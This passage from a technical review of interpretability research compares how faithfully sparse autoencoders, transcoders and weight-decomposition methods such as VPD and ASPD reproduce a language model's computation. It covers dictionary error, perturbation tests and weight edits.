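The dense component may contain more than noise. A feature that is active on most inputs takes up one of the few active places on each of them, so training for sparsity discourages a dictionary from learning it. Some dictionaries learn such dense features anyway. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that these features represent and trained new SAEs, which learned few dense features. This suggests that dense features come from the model's activations, although many researchers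 had suspected that they were accidents of training. Some track the position in the text, and others relate to parts of speech or to the letters of the next word.

Curved features cause a different problem. Some models represent the days of the week or the months as points around a circle, and a dictionary made of single directions can only cover the circle piece by piece. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on curves of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries kept explaining more of the variance as features were added, even when the features far outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupies. A sparse dictionary can therefore express a curve, but it needs many features to do so.

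Those features are then not available for anything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could cost. They treat training as the problem of dividing N dictionary features among the model's true features so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often true feature i occurs, and Lᵢ is the loss on it when it receives nᵢ of the N dictionary elements. The assumptions are that pᵢ is proportional to i^−(1+α) and that Lᵢ = nᵢ^−β. When β is small, the loss keeps falling slowly as the dictionary covers a curve more finely.

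If β is larger than α, the number of true features in the dictionary grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would find only 5.4 times as many true features. In one simulation, a single common curved feature took up so much of a dictionary with 100 million features that the dictionary found only 3 million true ones. Rare features would then remain in the error because of the curve, even though each is a single direction that a dictionary could easily represent.

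Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in practice, because nobody knows α or β for a real model. When they trained SAEs on artificial curves whose points also varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping. If real curves vary in the same way, they may not use up much of the dictionary.

Claflin's *Feature Integration Spaces* proposes that activations encode how features combine as well as which ones are present. On this view, ordinary SAEs would also miss how features combine, because a sum of separate directions captures only which ones are present.

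### How large the error really is

Published figures for explained variance can make the error look much smaller than it is. In many models, a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly. If it holds a share w of the variance, then

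unexplained share outside that direction ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

Their SAEs for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. Across the models they measured, standard SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside that direction. The problem is milder in the two Gemma models that Engels and colleagues studied, where the main direction accounts for 70% to 78% of the total variance.

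Part of this error was avoidable. Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. The error in the other directions fell by 33.9% for Qwen, but only by 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models they tested.

Even an accurate figure for the variance explained is a poor indicator of how many features are missing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data in which the true features were known and some were much more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Rare features contribute little to the total variance, so a dictionary can miss most of them without a large increase in its error.

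Another approach is to stop judging dictionaries by their reconstruction error. End-to-end training optimises a dictionary to preserve the model's final predictions, so the dictionary doesn't need to reproduce parts of an activation that the model doesn't use. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that, in a 2024 study by Braun and colleagues, dictionaries trained only in this way learned different features from different random starting points. The features were stable when training also required the dictionary to match the model's activations in later layers.

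## Whether each reconstruction computes the way the model does

A dictionary with a small reconstruction error may still compute its outputs through steps the model doesn't take. So may a parameter decomposition, even if its components sum exactly to the model's weights. Interventions are the main test for this, and Shabalin and Piotrowski also want a perturbation to have the same effect in a replacement model as in the original.

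### What an error node guarantees

Suppose a layer computes y = x² and a transcoder predicts ŷ = 1.5x. On a prompt where x = 2, the true output is 4 and the prediction is 3, so the error node adds 1. The corrected transcoder computes 1.5x + 1, which matches the layer at x = 2 but gives 5.5 instead of 9 at x = 3.

Ameisen and colleagues' comparison with a Taylor approximation overstates how closely a reconstruction with an error node follows the function near the chosen point. A first-order Taylor approximation matches the function's value at that point and also its slope, which is 4 here. An error node corrects only the value and leaves the slope at 1.5, so even a tiny change in x has less than half its true effect.

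*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same outputs. This objection applies to the exact match on one prompt and to the 50% of test prompts on which the full replacement model agreed with the 18-layer model. Perturbation tests give stronger evidence about whether a reconstruction computes the way the model does.

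### Perturbing the model and its replacement

Ameisen and colleagues ran three sets of tests. In the first, they ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all paths in the graph, predicted the change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

The second set of experiments looked at pairs of features. The researchers ablated each feature in a graph, recorded how the activations of later features changed in the real model, and compared these changes with the influence in the graph. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.72, where 1 means they agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The graphs are therefore fairly good at ranking which features affect a given feature most. But both quantities were absolute values, so the correlation doesn't measure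 whether the graph gets the sign of an effect right.

Some of the agreement is also nearly automatic. If attention patterns are fixed, removing feature A removes a known vector from the residual stream, and the direct effect on feature B depends only on how much of that vector B reads, which is also how the graph calculates the direct edge from A to B. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the effect carries over from B to a third feature, C, and on to the output. A single correlation over all pairs doesn't separate these later effects from the direct ones.

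In the third set, they applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the real model, with attention patterns fixed in both. Each perturbation changed an earlier feature, added the direction that a feature reads, or added a random direction. At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones and compared the resulting changes in the two models.

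One layer after the intervention, the predicted and true changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the true change, a cosine similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the predicted change's length. Most of the error at this layer would then come from the direction of the predicted change, and very little from its length.

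The discrepancies compound over later layers. The direction becomes gradually less accurate, and the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed divisors cause the errors in size. The real model rescales its residual stream after a perturbation, but the local replacement model can't. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities to CLTs. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries it then grew slightly faster.

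The successful interventions in Anthropic's case studies tested much coarser predictions, so they conflict with these results less than they seem to. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features at once, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero barely changed the output. In the acronym example, inhibiting the "say _A" group at a strength of 1 had only a minor effect on the output, while a strength of 5 had a clear one. In such tests, the graph can predict the direction of an effect correctly even when it predicts the size poorly.

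### How sparsity can reward the wrong mechanism

Training a transcoder to match every layer's output should limit how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which probably forces them to be the same algorithm. But the transcoder still has some freedom in how it computes each step, and Olah shows how a sparsity penalty can lead it to use a different mechanism from the model's.

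The model in the example takes the absolute value of every entry in a vector. Two neurons per entry are enough, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three entries and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates for this vector and outputs a copy of it. Using one active feature instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty. The transcoder's output is correct, but the model does not treat that input differently from any other.

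The model and the transcoder have different slopes. A small change to the first entry affects only the first output in the model, but in the transcoder it changes the activation of the memorising feature and therefore all three outputs. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, the tables of slopes from every input to every output. This removed the memorising feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the note as very preliminary and doesn't think a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition probably adds small slopes that aren't worth reproducing.

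A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom than this, because a feature in an early layer can directly supply the output of a much later one. Ameisen and colleagues point out a possible case in the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen. In the graph with per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other through several layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful to the model.

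*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training loss encourages such shortcuts. Its example is a handmade network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer fires if both are true. A per-layer transcoder recovered these two steps. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer transcoder also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table over the 16 possible inputs and wrote the second layer's output directly.

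An intervention shows that the CLT computes the answer differently from the real network. When both XORs are true, setting the result of the first to zero before the second layer reads it changes the network's answer from true to false. The CLT's answer stays true because it never used that intermediate result. Yet the CLT's dictionary error is zero on every input, so an attribution graph would have perfect replacement and completeness scores.

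The sparsity loss that Anthropic uses favors one feature that writes to several layers over separate features for each layer. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length 2. Four separate features, one for each layer, have a total length of 4. If the activations and the constant c are all 1, the loss is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 for the single feature and 4 tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 for the four. Once a feature is active in an early layer, letting it write to later ones therefore adds little to the loss.

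This is harder to show in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. A CLT for GPT-2 small had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily with depth.

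The two kinds of transcoder can also suggest different explanations of the same prediction. When Gemma continues the text of the MIT software licence with "sell", the per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also respond to such lists in other texts, and inhibiting them makes the model predict "selling". The CLT graph lacks these features and suggests that the model has simply memorised the licence. The per-layer explanation has better support here, since the interventions were on the real model. But it could still include steps the model doesn't take, and the paper describes its evidence from language models as preliminary.

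Readers of an earlier version, a forum post, questioned how much the toy example proves. One pointed out that a single layer can compute the whole function, and asked whether it matters if the CLT computes it that way. The authors replied that a CLT is meant to reveal how the model solved the task, and the model used two steps. Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, and cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange, one of the authors, agreed that this would be a useful test but thought faithfulness requires more, because two models can use different methods and still give the same output on every input.

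A third reader had already tried the remedy the authors considered most promising, which penalizes a feature separately for each layer it writes to. On CLTs for Qwen 3, this barely changed how active features were spread across layers. That informal result suggests the joined length isn't the main cause of the concentration in early layers. Even with separate penalties, one early feature may still incur a smaller total penalty than a chain of several.

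### Transcoders under three protocols

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how transcoders and VPD respond to a different kind of change. They replaced the MLPs of their four-layer language model and measured the rise in cross-entropy loss under three protocols:

- With clean inputs, all four MLPs are replaced, but each transcoder reads the residual stream that the original model computed.
- With errors passed on, each transcoder reads the stream as the earlier transcoders have left it.
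- In the single-layer test, only one MLP is replaced at a time.

A perfect copy of each MLP would do equally well under all three protocols. Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate sets of transcoders under each protocol. They trained them end to end to minimize the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, because VPD also trains on final predictions.

| Method | Added loss when tested as trained | Added loss under another protocol |
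|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 with errors passed on |
| Per-layer transcoders, errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 with clean inputs |
| Per-layer transcoders, single layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 with all four inserted |
| VPD | Trained on random and adversarial masks | About 0.32 to 0.42 in all three tests |

An added loss of 0.18 nats means the correct tokens keep about 84% of their original probability, as a geometric mean. At 2.9 to 3.5 nats, they keep 3% to 6%. CLTs followed the same pattern.

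Bushnaq and colleagues think that the transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors. Suppose the first transcoder always writes 10% too little in some direction. Training on the final predictions puts little pressure on it to improve if a later transcoder can supply the missing 10%. Together they predict well, but the later transcoder no longer copies its own MLP. When the test conditions change, the earlier errors change too, and the learned correction adds error instead of cancelling it.

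Unfamiliar inputs could also explain part of the failure. Transcoders trained on clean inputs have never received a stream containing errors, so they might do badly on one even if they hadn't learned to compensate. The single-layer transcoders had never received such a stream either, and they couldn't have learned to compensate because each was trained with the rest of the model intact. Inserting all four at once raised the loss by less than 1 nat. The jointly trained transcoders raised it much more, which supports the idea that they compensate.

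VPD avoids these collapses but doesn't have the lowest loss in every test. With clean inputs and 16 active features per layer, the matching transcoders added 0.23 nats, while VPD added about 0.42. Bushnaq and colleagues expect a faithful method to do worse here, because a method that can compensate for a known pattern of errors should do better when that pattern occurs.

It is a little puzzling that VPD's figures stay so steady, because replacing one layer should normally do less harm than replacing four, as it did for the single-layer transcoders. The figures are also higher than the 0.23 nats that VPD lost when all 24 matrices kept only their active subcomponents, so the two tests can't have used identical conditions. The comparison is good evidence that VPD doesn't depend on one protocol, but weaker evidence that it copies each layer accurately.

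The results also don't apply directly to the CLTs used in circuit tracing, which train on the activations at every layer. This leaves less room for one layer to correct another. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained their transcoders in this usual way, VPD added less loss for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total weights. This advantage disappeared when both methods trained on final predictions, so it may have come partly from training VPD on the quantity that the test measured.

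### Changing the weights through a subcomponent

A subcomponent is part of a weight matrix, so a researcher can test it by subtracting it from the original model, without a replacement model. After the text "< u , v", the small language model gives a closing ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this probability to two subcomponents in the MLPs of different layers. Removing one lowered the probability to 0.158, removing the other to 0.243, and removing both to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, which suggests that the two subcomponents help to select the angled bracket specifically.

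They also edited the model by hand, with the aim of making every emoticon a surprised face, ":o". A simple rule about colons wouldn't work, because most colons don't begin emoticons. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and chose one with write direction u and read direction v. They replaced u with a vector along the direction that raises the logit of "o":

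W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

Here û is that direction scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. Because v·x is negative at the start of an emoticon, the minus sign makes the edit add a positive amount of û.

The edit raised the probability of "o" where they wanted it to, but it had side effects, which they measured as the KL divergence from the original model. They measured this once on the 20 tokens either side of each place where the subcomponent mattered, and once on all tokens where it didn't. For comparison, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that learns a small change to a weight matrix. The training rewarded "o" after the start of an emoticon and penalised changes to nearby predictions.

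An adapter trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit on nearby tokens, but larger ones on the rest of the text. With 947 examples, the adapter had smaller side effects than the manual edit on both. Bushnaq and colleagues call the edit a proof of concept and say they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for emoticons. The editing technique was the first they tried. They suggest such edits could be useful when there are few labelled examples or when people need to understand what the edit does.

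The edit isn't evidence that the exact sum is necessary. The formula for W′ works for any vectors u and v, whether or not uvᵀ belongs to a set that sums to W. A successful edit needs a direction v that picks out emoticons and little else. The sum might help a method find such a direction, but this experiment has no comparison to test that.

### The exact sum and the training

Unlike a transcoder, VPD has parts that sum to the weights, keeps the model's architecture, and trains under many different ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues credit all three differences for its stability across the protocols. VPD's training masks a random selection of matrices at each step, which already creates conditions similar to both clean inputs and inputs with errors. The researchers trained each transcoder under a single protocol, so the comparison can't show how a transcoder would do after equally varied training.

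The VPD run without the adversarial loss differs from the main decomposition only in its training. Its parts and Δ still sum exactly to the model's weights, so it matches the model when every part is fully on, as the main decomposition does. But it did much worse when the inactive parts were mostly off, and the optimizer could find masks with a "worse-than-random" reconstruction loss. The exact sum is therefore not enough to make the inactive parts safe to remove.

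This kind of training also seems to help without an exact sum. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained transcoders with a "bridging loss", intended to make their outputs work with the rest of the model. Without this loss, activation reconstruction error stayed very low, but the KL divergence rose when the transcoders replaced parts of the model, most of all in the final layers. So training alone can considerably improve how a transcoder behaves when swapped in, although this result comes from a different task and doesn't reproduce the three protocols.

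Feature splitting should show the effect of the exact sum most clearly, since in theory components that must sum to the weights can't split without limit. Bushnaq and colleagues compared small and large versions of each method, and measured the share of parts in the small version that had more than one close match in the large one. They counted two parts as a match if the directions they write had a cosine similarity above 0.5. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders when the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, and 2.7% for VPD with a similar increase in size.

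However, VPD's parts may have few matches of any kind. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points, the best match had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 for write directions and 0.28 for whole subcomponents. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81, and CLTs scored 0.61. The low count of double matches may therefore partly reflect this instability, although the pattern held for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7.

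In practice, the exact sum doesn't determine how a training run divides the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. They also note that transcoders trained end to end were no more stable than VPD, at 0.44 for per-layer transcoders and 0.35 for CLTs, so training on final predictions may be a cause of the instability.

Ablation tests can't distinguish between decompositions of parts that are always important, because those parts are never masked. Replying to a reader's question about this on their forum post, Bushnaq and colleagues agreed that their method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer that are all used on every token. It can find a single mechanism of this kind, such as attention to the previous token, which they captured with two subcomponents.

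VPD's developers made all the direct comparisons between VPD and transcoders, using one four-layer model. These comparisons show that varied ablations during training improve a decomposition whose parts already sum to the weights. Measuring what the requirement to sum to the weights contributes would take an experiment that relaxes it but keeps the varied ablations.

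## Experiments that relax the requirement to sum to the weights

### An early objection to the summation loss

When Bushnaq and colleagues released SPD in June 2025, a reader argued that the summation loss left the method with almost nothing to find. The reader reasoned that a single weight matrix is a linear map, so if it acts on more features than it has dimensions, components that have to sum to it can only give back the whole map, as happened with the identity matrix in the pentagon network. The reader wanted one component per feature and would accept components that summed to more than the weights, because in superposition the same weights take part in several computations.

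A member of the team replied that a matrix stays a single component only when the network uses it as one linear map. A nonlinear function after the matrix usually prevents this. Suppose a row r of the matrix feeds a ReLU neuron, and r·x = −3 on some input x. The neuron outputs zero with or without the row, so a component made of that row is unimportant on that input, but it matters on inputs where r·x is positive. The team member added that in the team's theoretical models of superposition, the separate circuits' weights sum to the network's weights.

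The reader then pointed out that an MLP's output matrix has no nonlinear function directly after it. The team member expected networks to use many of these matrices as single linear maps anyway, because more selective uses add a lot of noise, and wanted SPD to show this where it happens. They never agreed on whether a method should split such a map into one part per feature.

The later decomposition of a language model shows how much of an exact sum can come from parts that nobody can interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues found only 848 live subcomponents in the second of the model's four layers. That layer's six weight matrices have a combined rank of 4,608 if each has full rank. The live subcomponents are rank-one matrices, so they can supply at most 848 of that rank and can't sum to the weights alone. Dead subcomponents and Δ must supply the other 3,760 or more, though their entries may be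 small.

### An exact sum fitted to two sentences

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, kept the summation loss but ran a version of SPD on GPT-2 small with only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Only 96 subcomponents were active. Two in the first MLP responded only to parts of Bryant's name, and one only to "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on 100 other facts.

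However, Christensen and Smith noticed that the method could produce a circuit that the original model doesn't use. Two sentences use only a small part of the model, so training can build a new, shorter circuit out of components that would otherwise be idle. For example, a few components in the last layer could write "golf" directly, without the steps the model uses to get there. Even with a coefficient of one million, the summation loss can't rule this out, because other idle components can cancel the new circuit in the sum. To discourage such circuits, they added losses computed with only a random selection of layers replaced. A new circuit then can't rely on the rest of the decomposition and may not work with the original layers.

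They also decomposed a two-layer toy transformer that looks for an earlier copy of a marker token and repeats whatever followed it. The summation loss fell to 0.000000003 and the reconstruction loss to 0.0001, but the first layer's attention patterns still had a KL divergence of 0.385 from those of the original model. This may be harmless, since the task depends on only one token's attention in that layer. But it shows that, on a narrow task, a decomposition can sum almost exactly to the weights and match the model's outputs while still differing from it internally.

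In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey describe another problem with using so few prompts. The activations span only part of the space, and the training places no useful limits on what a component does elsewhere. Suppose W is the identity matrix in two dimensions, and every activation on the chosen prompts has the form (a, 0). This split is exact:

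I = (1, 0)(1, 5)ᵀ + (−5, 1)(0, 1)ᵀ

On the prompts, the first part produces the whole output and the second part outputs zero, so masking the second part has no effect and the decomposition passes every test. But the 5 is arbitrary, and any other number would also pass if the second part changed to match. On an activation of (0, 1) from some other text, deleting the first part changes the output from (0, 1) to (−5, 1). If the 5 were a 0, the same deletion would leave that output unchanged.

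### A leftover of any size

Vigouroux and Sharkey propose targeted parameter decomposition, which trains simultaneously on the text whose processing they want to explain (the target) and on a sample of the model's ordinary training data. The method doesn't penalize the size of Δ, which can have full rank and hold everything the target doesn't use. On target text, an optimizer ablates Δ and the inactive subcomponents to do as much damage as possible, while on ordinary text Δ stays fully on.

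The importance penalty applies to both sets. In the two-dimensional example, the arbitrary 5 would make the first part important on (0, 1). If the 5 were a 0, the part would not be needed there, so training on ordinary text would push the 5 towards zero.

With three inputs of the network that computes 100 functions as the target, the method found exactly the three matching subcomponents in the first matrix, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. Vigouroux and Sharkey also applied the method to the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". They found 77 subcomponents, of which 69 had a close match in separate decompositions of one prompt or the other. Two runs from different random starting points also agreed well, especially on read directions.

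The full decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. Much of the difference comes from the small amount of target data. The prompts have three tokens each and share the first, so each matrix receives only five different activation vectors. Five rank-one matrices are always enough to reproduce a matrix's output on five vectors, so 120 are enough for all 24 matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey say the method can merge subcomponents that always act together on the target, so the 77 are not simply a subset of the 1,708.

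Their larger experiment on this model targeted CSS, the styling language for web pages. Using about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition, they found 1,638 subcomponents, with an average of 89.6 active per token. The KL divergence under adversarial masks was 0.45. The full decomposition had a divergence of 0.93 with 205 active subcomponents, but its standard evaluation used general text, which may be harder to reconstruct than CSS.

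They then ran the model with only these 1,638 subcomponents. On CSS, the KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6, so the submodel gives the original's predicted tokens about 55% of their original probability. On other languages, the divergence was at least 2, and the submodel tended to repeat one word, such as "the" in English. The subcomponents therefore capture much of what is specific to CSS, although leaving out Δ still makes the submodel noticeably worse at matching the original on CSS.

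Some subcomponents have narrow roles. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number, and another helps predict a hyphen after a CSS keyword. Both are in MLP output matrices, where the reader of the SPD paper had expected this family of methods to struggle.

### Edits that need ordinary text

Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated the numpy and pandas experiment on a 12-layer model. They compared their method with a naive baseline that used only the two prompts and no Δ. Both methods reproduced the model's output on the prompts. Every subcomponent from the baseline had large side effects on other text when ablated, but many from the targeted method did not. Ablating the subcomponents specific to one prompt removed its completion entirely, while the KL divergence on other sequences stayed below 0.01.

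They also exchanged the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, so that the part that read "numpy" wrote what the "pandas" part had written, and vice versa. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and changed little on most other text. They had chosen both pairs in advance and tried no others. The result is good evidence that the subcomponents act as separate connections in the model, because the training never included such exchanges.

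The baseline differs from the targeted method in both its data and its treatment of Δ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But in the toy version of the baseline, Vigouroux and Sharkey ran the original SPD with its summation loss, and the components were still arbitrary outside the target data. Training on ordinary text therefore seems to do more to prevent side effects than keeping Δ small.

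A large Δ can hide a backup circuit. A full decomposition might still capture the backup as subcomponents that matter on other text, but in a targeted decomposition it may end up in Δ, which is not split into subcomponents. Someone trying to erase a fact from the model could then leave a working copy behind.

Vigouroux and Sharkey tested for this redundancy by removing subcomponents one at a time, first from the full model and then from the active parts alone. If a removal does little harm in the full model but noticeable harm in the active parts, the rest of the model probably contains a substitute. They found many such cases in a toy model they had trained to copy a number in two redundant ways, some in the CSS decomposition, and no clear sign of any for numpy and pandas. But the test works only when the full model almost completely compensates for the removal, so it can miss partial substitutes.

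### A transcoder as a weight decomposition

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai drop the sum altogether in *Weights Read and Write Features*. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), trains an SAE on the residual stream and gives each of its features a rank-one matrix. When a feature is active, its matrix is on. The matrices together predict the output of a weight matrix W:

ŷ = Σ_(c active) u_c(v_c·x)

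Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the true output y = Wx, along with the SAE's own reconstruction error. It uses no Δ, summation loss or ablation. The difference y − ŷ is a dictionary error, as it is for a transcoder.

Cao and colleagues also argue that a transcoder is a kind of parameter decomposition. If each component is active when v_c·x is positive, the formula becomes Σ u_c ReLU(v_c·x), which is a transcoder without biases. The encoder supplies the read directions v_c, and the decoder supplies the write directions u_c. For any one input x, the active rank-one matrices sum to a matrix whose product with x approximates Wx.

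But that matrix can change from input to input, and the components need not sum to W. The simplest example is a layer that outputs its single input unchanged, so W = 1. A transcoder needs two features for this, one for positive numbers with u = v = 1 and one for negative numbers with u = v = −1. Its output is always exact, but each component is u·v = 1, so the two sum to 2. Subtracting the "positive" component from W leaves 0, so the edited layer also outputs 0 for negative numbers, where that component was never active. A transcoder is therefore a weight decomposition only in a weaker sense than the one Bushnaq and colleagues use.

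### Scores on three models

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD, VPD and a transcoder of this kind on one weight matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Random guessing scores 0.20 on their intruder test.

For the editing test, they chose a feature of a separate SAE trained on the matrix's output. They deleted the components of W that appeared to affect this feature most, then measured the feature's share of the total change in SAE features. The edit ratio is this share divided by the share when the same number of components are deleted at random, so random editing scores 1.

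| Method | Intruder score (GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen) | Edit ratio (GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68, 0.62, 0.57 | 3.1, 2.7, 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54, 0.29, 0.60 | 3.0, 4.3, 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37, 0.20, 0.22 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 |
| VPD with a local loss | 0.43, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 |

The local loss in the last row is ASPD's penalty on the difference between y and ŷ. Both methods that drop the requirement to sum to the weights did much better than VPD, although their edits were less precise than the ratios suggest. Even in ASPD's best result, on Qwen, only 5.3% of the total change fell on the chosen feature.

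These results don't show that the requirement to sum to the weights limited VPD's performance. ASPD and the transcoder also differ from VPD in how they choose the active components and in training on the matrix's own output. When Cao and colleagues counted only importances above 0.1, VPD with the local loss scored 0.38 on Gemma and 0.34 on Qwen while still using the summation loss. Its Gemma score was better than the transcoder's.

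### Adding and removing the summation loss

The nearest thing to a controlled test is a further set of runs in which Cao and colleagues added the summation loss to the transcoder and removed it from VPD with the local loss:

| Method | Intruder score (GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen) | Edit ratio (GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.54, 0.29, 0.60 | 3.0, 4.3, 2.5 |
| Transcoder with the summation loss | 0.45, 0.24, 0.36 | 1.6, 2.2, 2.6 |
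| VPD with a local loss | 0.43, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 |
| The same without the summation loss | 0.42, 0.24, 0.28 | 0.3, 0.0, 1.1 |

The summation loss made the transcoder's features harder to interpret, especially on Qwen. This may be because components that give the right output don't always sum to the weights. In the layer with W = 1, for example, each of the two components has to equal 1 to give the right output, so they sum to 2. Adding a third component of −1 that never activates would correct the sum, but it wouldn't help explain what the layer does.

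Removing the summation loss from VPD changed little. Cao and colleagues write that VPD became more interpretable on the two larger models when they removed losses, but removing the summation loss had this effect only on Qwen, and the difference was small. On Gemma, removing it lowered the edit ratio from 0.7 to 0.0. It is hard to conclude much from these results, because random deletions did better in both cases.

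Cao and colleagues removed VPD's penalty on the size of the leftover, Δ, but kept the random and adversarial ablations. These ablations can switch Δ off, so they already discourage the model from depending on it. Removing the penalty had a weak effect, which agrees with the view of Bushnaq and colleagues that the ablation tests should in principle make the penalty unnecessary.

The ablation losses had larger effects. Adding random ablations to the transcoder lowered its intruder scores to between 0.18 and 0.24. Cao and colleagues tried only random ablations on the transcoder because adding adversarial ones would have required changing its design. Removing the ablation losses from VPD lowered its intruder score on GPT-2 from 0.43 to 0.28 but raised it slightly on the larger models. Removing them also lowered the edit ratio on all three models.

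### How well they set up VPD

The VPD runs also differ from the original in ways that could have hurt their results. Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens, compared with about 13 billion for Bushnaq and colleagues. They also used 24,576 subcomponents for a matrix in GPT-2 of the same shape as the original's MLP input matrices, which had 3,072 each. Bushnaq and colleagues say the exact number isn't very important, but recommend staying within about a factor of two of the number that training ends up using.

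Cao and colleagues set the coefficient on the importance penalty to 0.00001, a twentieth of the original value. A lower value may be reasonable when only one matrix is studied, since ablating it does less damage than ablating 24. But they used the same coefficient for all three models and kept both of the original learning rates, although Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning the coefficient and the learning rates for each new model.

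The strength of their summation loss is also unclear. The original multiplies the mean squared entry of Δ by ten million. Cao and colleagues give a coefficient of 1,000 and write the loss as a sum over entries. If their code computes the loss as written, each squared entry counts about 2,800 times as much as in the original. If it averages over entries instead, each squared entry counts about 1/830 as much on GPT-2.

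Bushnaq and colleagues recommend raising this coefficient until the model performs almost as well with every subcomponent on and Δ left out. Cao and colleagues don't report how much performance drops in this test. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the subcomponents came close to summing to W in any of the runs, so comparing runs with and without the summation loss gives weak evidence in either direction.

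### What the scores measure

None of these scores directly measures mechanistic faithfulness. The intruder test checks whether the texts that activate a component resemble one another. Another test checks whether those texts resemble the texts for the SAE feature that the component affects most. A component could pass both tests without being part of how the model computes anything.

The editing test does change the weights, but it measures the effect only at the output of the same matrix. Deleting a set of components changes that output by

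W′x − Wx = −Σ u_c(v_c·x)

The right side doesn't contain W, so the change is the same whether or not the components belong to a set that sums to W. Cao and colleagues don't report how any of these edits affect the model's predictions, or how the decompositions respond to adversarial masks. The test gives evidence about whether a component reads and writes something specific, which is useful for editing, but a component can do this without being one of the pieces that make up W.

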